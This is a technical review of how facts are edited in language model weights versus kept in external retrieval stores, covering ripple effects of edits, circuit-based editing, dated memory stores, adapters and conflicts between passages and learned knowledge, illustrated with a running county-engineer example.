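CounterFact mostly tests whether an edit changes one answer and leaves others alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked what else should change when a fact is edited. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, that person's siblings may need a new mother too. Their test, RippleEdits, covers such logical consequences, two-step questions and other names for the same subject. It also checks that an edit leaves the subject's other facts alone, and that adding one item to a list doesn't remove the rest.

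Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, report that editing methods typically score above 90 per cent on the edited fact but struggle to exceed 50 per cent on its consequences, even in the simplest RippleEdits task. They found that an edit was more likely to carry over to a related fact when the gradients for the two facts pointed in similar directions. This makes sense because a change to the weights can only improve a second answer if that answer depends on the same weights in a similar way, which a logical connection between the two facts doesn't guarantee.

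*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst in RippleEdits on the two-step questions. Using a test called MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that accuracy generally fell further when questions required three or four steps. When Zhao, He and colleagues reran that test in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), GPT-2 XL could state 61.5 per cent of the facts edited with ROME but answered only 12.5 per cent of the multi-step questions that depended on them. Part of the gap probably comes from small models' general weakness at such questions. Fine-tuned facts show a similar gap, which Dai and colleagues partly closed by moving a model's own states between layers.

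An edit made with ROME or MEMIT does not carry over to the reversed question. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits under both methods. How an edit spreads depends on the keys, and the two sentences produce different keys because they start from different subjects. The developer would need one edit for the Orrin Valley and another for Verrel, and neither would change how the model answers a question that starts with Castane.

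### Overriding a fact without removing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows that edits can succeed in layers other than those where causal tracing locates a fact, so ROME's success does not confirm that tracing finds where models store facts. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at several layers. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range still worked. At ROME's usual layer, trace strength and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13).

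The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success across layers and facts, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 per cent. Much of that variation may come from the last layer, the only tested layer where the average score fell below 96 per cent. That would still support the same conclusion, because edits worked almost anywhere else. On other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than another 3.2 per cent. The paper suggests that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

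Holmov and colleagues tested what happens to the old fact after an edit. They trained a single mask, a pattern of weights to set to zero, to make edited models prefer their original answers across 3,000 different edits. In three models, removing between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82 per cent of edits that the mask had not been trained on. The mask could hardly have learned the answers themselves, because nearly all the subjects were new. The old facts must have survived in the layer's remaining weights or elsewhere in the network.

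Their measurements suggest that an edit adds an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, and that attention in later layers then responds too strongly to it. In GPT-2 XL, answers edited with ROME had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so the method seems to depend heavily on these shared weights. The test edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

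In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, such an edit leaves the old fact available (still stored) but makes it inaccessible (not retrievable). This helps explain why the old fact's consequences survive the edit, and why Slocum and colleagues found edited beliefs less consistent than those learned from synthetic documents.

### Editing a circuit

Later methods try to reduce these problems. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not disturb the knowledge it aims to preserve, WISE puts new facts in a separate memory within the model, and CaKE trains the model on generated multi-hop examples that use the new fact. Zhao and colleagues argue that an edit also needs to adjust the components that carry a fact into later steps of reasoning. Their method, MCircKE, looks for these components first:

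1. Write a multi-hop prompt from the old facts, such as one asking for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. Write a matching prompt about Lionel Messi.
2. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference between the two answers.
3. Keep the few thousand most important connections, which form the circuit.
4. Train LoRA matrices on the new fact, but only for the weights in the circuit.

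For the second step, the importance of a connection is roughly

(x_Santos − x_Messi) × average of ∂L/∂x

Here x is the signal passing along the connection, L is the loss, and the average covers five points on the path from the Messi prompt to the Santos prompt.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on versions of MQuAKE.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, edited fact | GPT-2 Large, multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B, edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop |
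|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the whole model | 48.9 | 24.1 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| ROME | 53.0 | 15.0 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 71.7 | 35.0 | 84.5 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 64.9 | 50.4 | 87.9 | 46.2 |

AlphaEdit and WISE both scored below 9 per cent on the multi-hop questions with GPT-2 Large. MCircKE's advantage was smaller in larger models. With GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3 per cent and CaKE scored 56.3 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly after an MCircKE edit.

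In a separate test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training the circuit gave 67.7 per cent accuracy on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3 per cent for training all the weights, 26.0 per cent for training only the feed-forward layers, and 15.1 per cent for training random connections. These results support the idea that changing an association is not enough for a model to reason with a new fact.

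But the method finds the circuit using a chain of relations that appears to match the one in the test question, although it isn't given the new answer. Developers usually won't have that advantage, because when they edit the county engineer's name, they won't know whether someone will later ask about bridge permits or salaries. The circuits for different facts overlapped much more than chance would predict, so a general circuit might serve many questions, but Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work. They also tested only single edits, so it's unclear whether the method would still work after a year of edits to keep up with the news.

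### Old traces without an index

If hundreds of reports called Castane the county engineer, the old fact is spread over several associations. Those reports helped to link the valley to her name, her name to her post, and the post to decisions about bridges. The developer could search a text archive for "county engineer" and find every passage that needs an end date. The weights can't be searched this way, because training keeps only the sum of its updates. Causal tracing doesn't solve the problem, since it examines one prompt at a time and its results don't predict where an edit will work.

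An edit itself can be easier to find. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of ROME's change can help identify the edited layer. But this identifies only the newest change, not the documents that led to the old answer.

An edit might also wrongly change the model's answers about earlier dates. ROME averages the subject's key over many preceding texts so that the new answer appears in any context, including after "In May". The edited model might therefore say that Verrel was county engineer in May, when Castane held the post. CounterFact doesn't test for this, because its edits replace true statements with false ones and include no date on which the answer changed.

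The edit also supplies the new fact without an episode. The original notice has a date, surrounding sentences and perhaps a publication's name, from which a model might learn something about the source. ROME receives only a prompt and an answer. The edited model may then name Verrel as county engineer, but the edit includes no document for it to recall.

### What a correct revision would be

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists this missing context among twelve open problems. It compares editing to belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. A classical answer is to restore consistency by giving up the beliefs that explain least, but philosophers have not agreed on how to identify those beliefs.

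Editing a fact is difficult partly because a new fact can fit many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The statement doesn't determine what probability the model should now assign to Obama being American. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believed, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

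The edit from Castane to Verrel is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that Castane left the post, in which case she was still county engineer when she closed the bridge, or that the old reports were wrong and Verrel held the post all along. Both cases have the same subject, relation and new object, but the correct answers about May differ. The edit doesn't include a date or a source, either of which would show which case applies.

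This doesn't excuse most of the measured failures. Once Verrel holds the post, for example, there is no doubt about who signs for the Orrin Bridge. Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the correct revision is known exactly. They generated sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, using fixed rules about which properties make others more likely. For example, a degree from an architecture school makes a career as an architect more likely. They trained a transformer from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate what each edit should change. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's, and its answers about related facts were often inconsistent with the edit.

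They also question whether language models have a single set of beliefs to revise. A model trained on many authors may instead reproduce what different authors would say in different contexts, which makes it unclear whose belief an edit changes. Next-token prediction on a fixed collection of text also doesn't require a model to learn how to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of similar training may not produce a rational revision. As possible counterevidence, they cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models can learn more from text marked as reliable.

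## Keeping the text outside the weights

A developer who wants answers about the Orrin Valley can keep the reports in a database and have a search program copy the relevant ones into the prompt, instead of training a model on them. The entry for the Castane report might hold its full text, its publication and issue, the date it appeared and the date the developer added it.

The model can then answer most of the six questions by reading. A search for the Orrin Bridge finds the same report as a search for Castane, so it no longer matters which name comes first. The date the report was added replaces the round of training.

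Text kept outside the weights is also simpler to update. When Tomas Verrel takes over, the developer adds the notice, and the old reports remain accurate for their dates. The developer can also correct or delete an entry without having to find its traces in billions of weights. *Learning to Remember* rates external stores strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and parametric memory weakest on auditing and deletion.

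All of this depends on finding the right report and keeping the text around it. In the order tests on novels, ordinary retrieval did poorly because it returned passages without information about their order.

### Which methods meet the five requirements

In *Position*, Pink and colleagues rate existing methods against their five properties of episodic memory:

| Method | Lasts | Explicit use | Single exposure | Specific to one occurrence | Keeps surroundings |
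|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary RAG | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| RAG with a graph | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Efficient fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knowledge editing | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Context distillation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The paper gives knowledge editing a "no" for single exposure but elsewhere says it resembles learning from a single instance. Ordinary RAG gets a "no" for surroundings because developers usually cut documents into chunks and store little about where each chunk came from, but they could attach a heading, a date and a position to each one.

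Pink and colleagues propose combining the methods. An agent would move episodes from its prompt into an external store, retrieve them when relevant, and gradually train its weights on the store's contents. This last step, consolidation, is meant to limit the store's growth and let the model learn general lessons from many episodes. They acknowledge the view that a good enough store would make consolidation unnecessary, but reply that such a store would require a lot of resources and would eventually have to discard some of its contents.

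### A store of dated events

In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) describe a store that organises memories by time:

1. A language model writes short summaries of the events in each text, called gists. It puts a date in front of each one and turns phrases such as "last week" into actual dates.
2. It also extracts facts as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds a date or a start and end date where it can.
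3. A program links each gist to the people and things it mentions, and to gists with similar meanings. Contradictory entries stay in the store.
4. When a question arrives, a language model searches this graph by meaning or by exact words. It can limit the search to a period, sort or count facts, follow links to related events, and search again before it answers.

Castane's post could therefore have an end date and Verrel's a start date, and a question about May would retrieve only Castane.

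The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini for all the systems they compared. LoCoMo asks about long generated conversations and REALTALK about real ones. Complex-TR and Test of Time require reasoning about dated facts, such as which employer someone worked for after another. A language model judged the answers, except on Test of Time, which required exact matches. These are the percentages of correct answers:

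| System | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary passage search | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| REMem, one search | 77.5 | 65.3 | 82.6 | 72.5 |
| REMem, several searches | 76.2 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

REMem's main benefit on conversations was a shorter prompt. With one search, it did about as well as a model with the whole conversation in its prompt, but used about 900 tokens per LoCoMo question instead of 26,000. That comparison excludes the processing needed to summarise everything beforehand. Several searches made a large difference only when the questions required reasoning about time. Even on those questions, a prompt designed for such reasoning raised ordinary passage search to 88.3 per cent on Complex-TR, although it did not improve the results on Test of Time.

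Removing the gists lowered REMem's LoCoMo score from 76.2 to 48.9 per cent, while removing the extracted facts lowered it only to 74.1 per cent. A sentence describing an event evidently helps much more than a bare subject, relation and object.

Finding an entry doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Of 100 errors on Complex-TR, 42 involved the right entities but the wrong period, and about 18 involved mistakes such as confusing "before" with "after". On LoCoMo, REMem also answered 43 per cent of the questions that had no answer in the conversation.

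REMem's tools return gists and facts, not the original passages. They would suit a question about when Castane closed the bridge, but the summary could easily omit the order in which the report mentions the ferry and the crack. It could just as easily omit the issue number, unless the developer tells the model to record it. For questions about wording or order, the store also has to keep the original text.

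### An adapter with a buffer of exact passages

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, combine a store of exact text with a change to the weights. Their system, CLAM, uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network:

1. The language model reads one of a user's past conversations, and the hypernetwork compresses the resulting activations into a state of fixed size.
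2. It merges this state with what it has kept from earlier conversations.
3. After the last conversation, it converts the merged state into a LoRA adapter for the language model, without any training on that user's history.
4. When the user asks a question, a search program finds the five most similar passages, each with its date, and puts them in the prompt in chronological order. The model answers with the adapter switched on.

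Leaving out some rescaling, the merging step is

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × new information

The hypernetwork computes a separate g, between 0 and 1, for each part of the state. Values near 0 preserve old information, and values near 1 overwrite it. Suri and Manocha trained the hypernetwork by context distillation on generated histories, giving the student only the adapter.

They tested each part separately on LoCoMo with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the range of correct answers across the models. A passage rarely states the answer to an open-domain question outright.

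| Memory | All questions | Questions about time | Open-domain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 22–24% | 5–10% | 33–38% |
| Exact passages only | 41–48% | 20–27% | 26–32% |
| Both | 48–55% | 27–40% | 47–55% |

The adapter alone did better than the passages alone on open-domain questions, but it did very poorly on questions about time. This is what one would expect if the weights mainly retain what many conversations have in common. The adapter alone was also weak on exact wording, scoring 4 to 6 per cent when a correct answer had to contain the reference answer word for word, compared with 19 to 20 per cent for the passages alone. Adding the adapter to the passages raised the score on this measure by at most 3 points.

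The adapter helped most on the 36 per cent of questions for which the search program missed the relevant evidence, adding 12 to 15 points. When the researchers supplied the right passages, it added about 5 points for two models and nothing for the third. They conclude that the weights hold information that retrieval cannot supply. But the adapter also includes a learned component that is the same for every user, so part of the gain may come from being better at answering this kind of question. Their control, an untrained adapter, doesn't rule this out. An adapter made from another user's history would be a better test.

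On LongMemEval-S, which has histories about 4.5 times as long, adding the adapter raised scores by only 2 to 6 points, gains not clearly different from zero. With passages alone, each of the three models correctly answered 18 of 29 questions about facts that had changed. With the adapter added, they answered 15, 16 and 20 correctly. These numbers are too small to show that the adapter retains outdated facts, but a developer would need to test for this.

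Suri and Manocha also fine-tuned all the weights directly on each history. These models scored 33 to 39 per cent on a subset of LoCoMo, well above the adapter alone, but only 5 to 8 per cent on the longer histories, where the adapter alone scored about 15 per cent. Suri and Manocha attribute the low scores to the length of the histories, but they also trained the models for only two passes through the longer ones, compared with eight on LoCoMo.

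Building CLAM's memory took about 10 seconds per LoCoMo conversation with the 4-billion-parameter model. A-Mem, a system in which a language model writes and links notes, took 26 minutes and 464 calls to the model. Deletion is less convenient with CLAM, because removing a conversation from its buffer leaves the conversation's effect on the adapter in place. The developer would have to rebuild the adapter from the remaining conversations.

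### Models trained to look facts up

A developer can also try to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, had a language model insert database lookups into Wikipedia text. The sentence about Verrel would become:

> The Orrin Valley's county engineer is [Orrin Valley, county engineer → Tomas Verrel] Tomas Verrel.

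They then trained new models on this text with the loss

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens that the database returns and 1 for the rest. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right query but not for producing the returned name. It still has to predict the name when the sentence continues, but it can copy it from the lookup, which is the purpose of the method.

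The table compares a model of this kind with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same corpus, and with the much larger Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Supported claims in biographies | Completing short facts | Questions about less common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

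The small model nearly matched Llama 2, which has 18 times as many parameters, on two tests and beat it on the third. But the small model could look up facts in a database of 54.6 million, while Llama 2 had only its weights, so the results partly reflect access to the database. In a fairer comparison at 355 million parameters, the lookup model beat a GPT-2 model with ordinary RAG on two of the three tests but did worse on short facts, scoring 58.7 per cent against 75.8 per cent.

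In a test with invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for the facts that the model was supposed to forget. Its answers then statistically resembled those of a model that had never learned those facts, and its other abilities didn't suffer. The weights still hold some facts, however, since the 382-million-parameter model completed 38.5 per cent of the short facts with its database switched off.

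A database of this kind is semantic memory outside the weights. The entry for Verrel has no date, source or surrounding text, so storing a fact this way makes it easy to change but doesn't provide episodic recall. *Co-LMLM* (2026) points out that the format also excludes anything that can't be expressed as a subject, a relation and an object, and that lookups depend on the exact wording of a query. It replaces the fixed format with an index of text spans.

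Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, let the model write free-form web searches instead. They inserted searches and their results into ordinary training text and left the results out of the loss. With search, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did at least as well on knowledge questions as a conventionally trained 3.3-billion-parameter model. The searches and results more than doubled the length of the Wikipedia training text. The models also did worse than conventional ones when they had to answer without supplied evidence.

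### When passages and weights disagree

If a developer has already trained a model on the old reports, the prompt may contain the notice about Verrel while the weights still favour Castane. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between supplied passages and from contradictions within the weights. All three could occur in the Orrin Valley, since the search program might return an old report alongside the notice.

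Models usually follow a single clear passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so in 94 to 100 per cent of cases when nothing else in the prompt referred to what they had learned in training. But the paper also cites an experiment in which, more than 60 per cent of the time, models disregarded a learned answer after reading a passage, even an irrelevant one. A search that returns an irrelevant passage can therefore be worse than no search, because the model may disregard a correct answer stored in its weights.

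*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor of a model failing to follow the passage in its prompt was how changeable the fact was, ahead of how popular it was. Changeable facts, such as appointments like Verrel's, are among those that most need an external store, but the model may also be less likely to follow a passage about them.

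Training a model to rely more on supplied text can make it more likely to repeat mistakes in that text. Ponkshe and colleagues gave their models altered evidence, such as a passage that put Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879, and the search-trained models followed it more readily than the conventional ones. The same tendency is useful when the passage is a correction. Adjusting the network directly isn't yet a dependable alternative. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that attention heads that favour the passage can switch to favouring memory when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

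Splitting a text into smaller passages can make the right evidence harder to use. In a test of CLAM on 180 questions, reducing the maximum passage length from 1,800 to 1,024 characters lowered accuracy from 45.6 to 40.6 per cent. Suri and Manocha explain that short passages lose the sentences that show what a pronoun or name refers to. Five short passages also contain less text than five long ones, which may have contributed to the drop.

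### Telling reading from remembering

When a passage and the weights support the same answer, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Abbas and colleagues identified some answers that came from the weights by altering the passages, but a developer can't rewrite the evidence for every question.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' internal states with and without a passage in the prompt, and used the differences to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

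The result shows that a familiar passage affects a model differently from a new one, but Yu and colleagues stress that it can't show which source produced a particular answer. The familiar passages in the main test were also older than the new ones, which might account for part of the signal, although most of the signal remained when the researchers matched the passages by topic. On another data set, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the different origins of the two groups of passages, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

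Another option is to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, four models answered simple questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt. Before asking about the source, the researchers removed the document from the model's cache or replaced it with another. The models' reports never changed. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report then matched the run that supplied the state.

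The reports therefore depended on this cached state. It might record that the document contained the answer or that the model used it, and the experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers also selected runs in which the original report was the expected one, so they didn't measure how often such reports are right. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to build cleaner tests by using questions that a model can answer only from the prompt or only from its weights.

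### Dividing the work

The evidence favours an external store for anything tied to one occasion, such as a date, a source, exact wording or the order of passages. It also favours one for facts that will change or may need to be deleted, and for arbitrary or rare facts such as an issue number. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that weights hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, with uneven coverage of rare subjects. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore hold about 2 gigabytes, which a large archive might exceed.

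The store should keep whole passages with their headings, dates and positions. Summaries like REMem's help with finding the right passage and reasoning about time, but they shouldn't replace the passages.

Weights are better suited to holding the skills and background knowledge a model needs to use the store. The model has to understand the question, know that a county engineer might be responsible for bridges, write a sensible search and compare the dates it finds. Stable knowledge that many documents share also belongs in the weights, since looking up every common fact would be slow and a failed search would leave the model without the fact. Yang and colleagues found that training on a collection can help a little even when the passages are available.

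Patterns across a long history, such as a user's tastes, fall between the two. CLAM's results give some support for storing such patterns in an adapter, preferably a separate one that the developer can rebuild from the stored text.

This division works best if the developer decides on it before training. If the model has already trained on the reports that call Castane the county engineer, deleting them from the store won't undo their effect on the weights.
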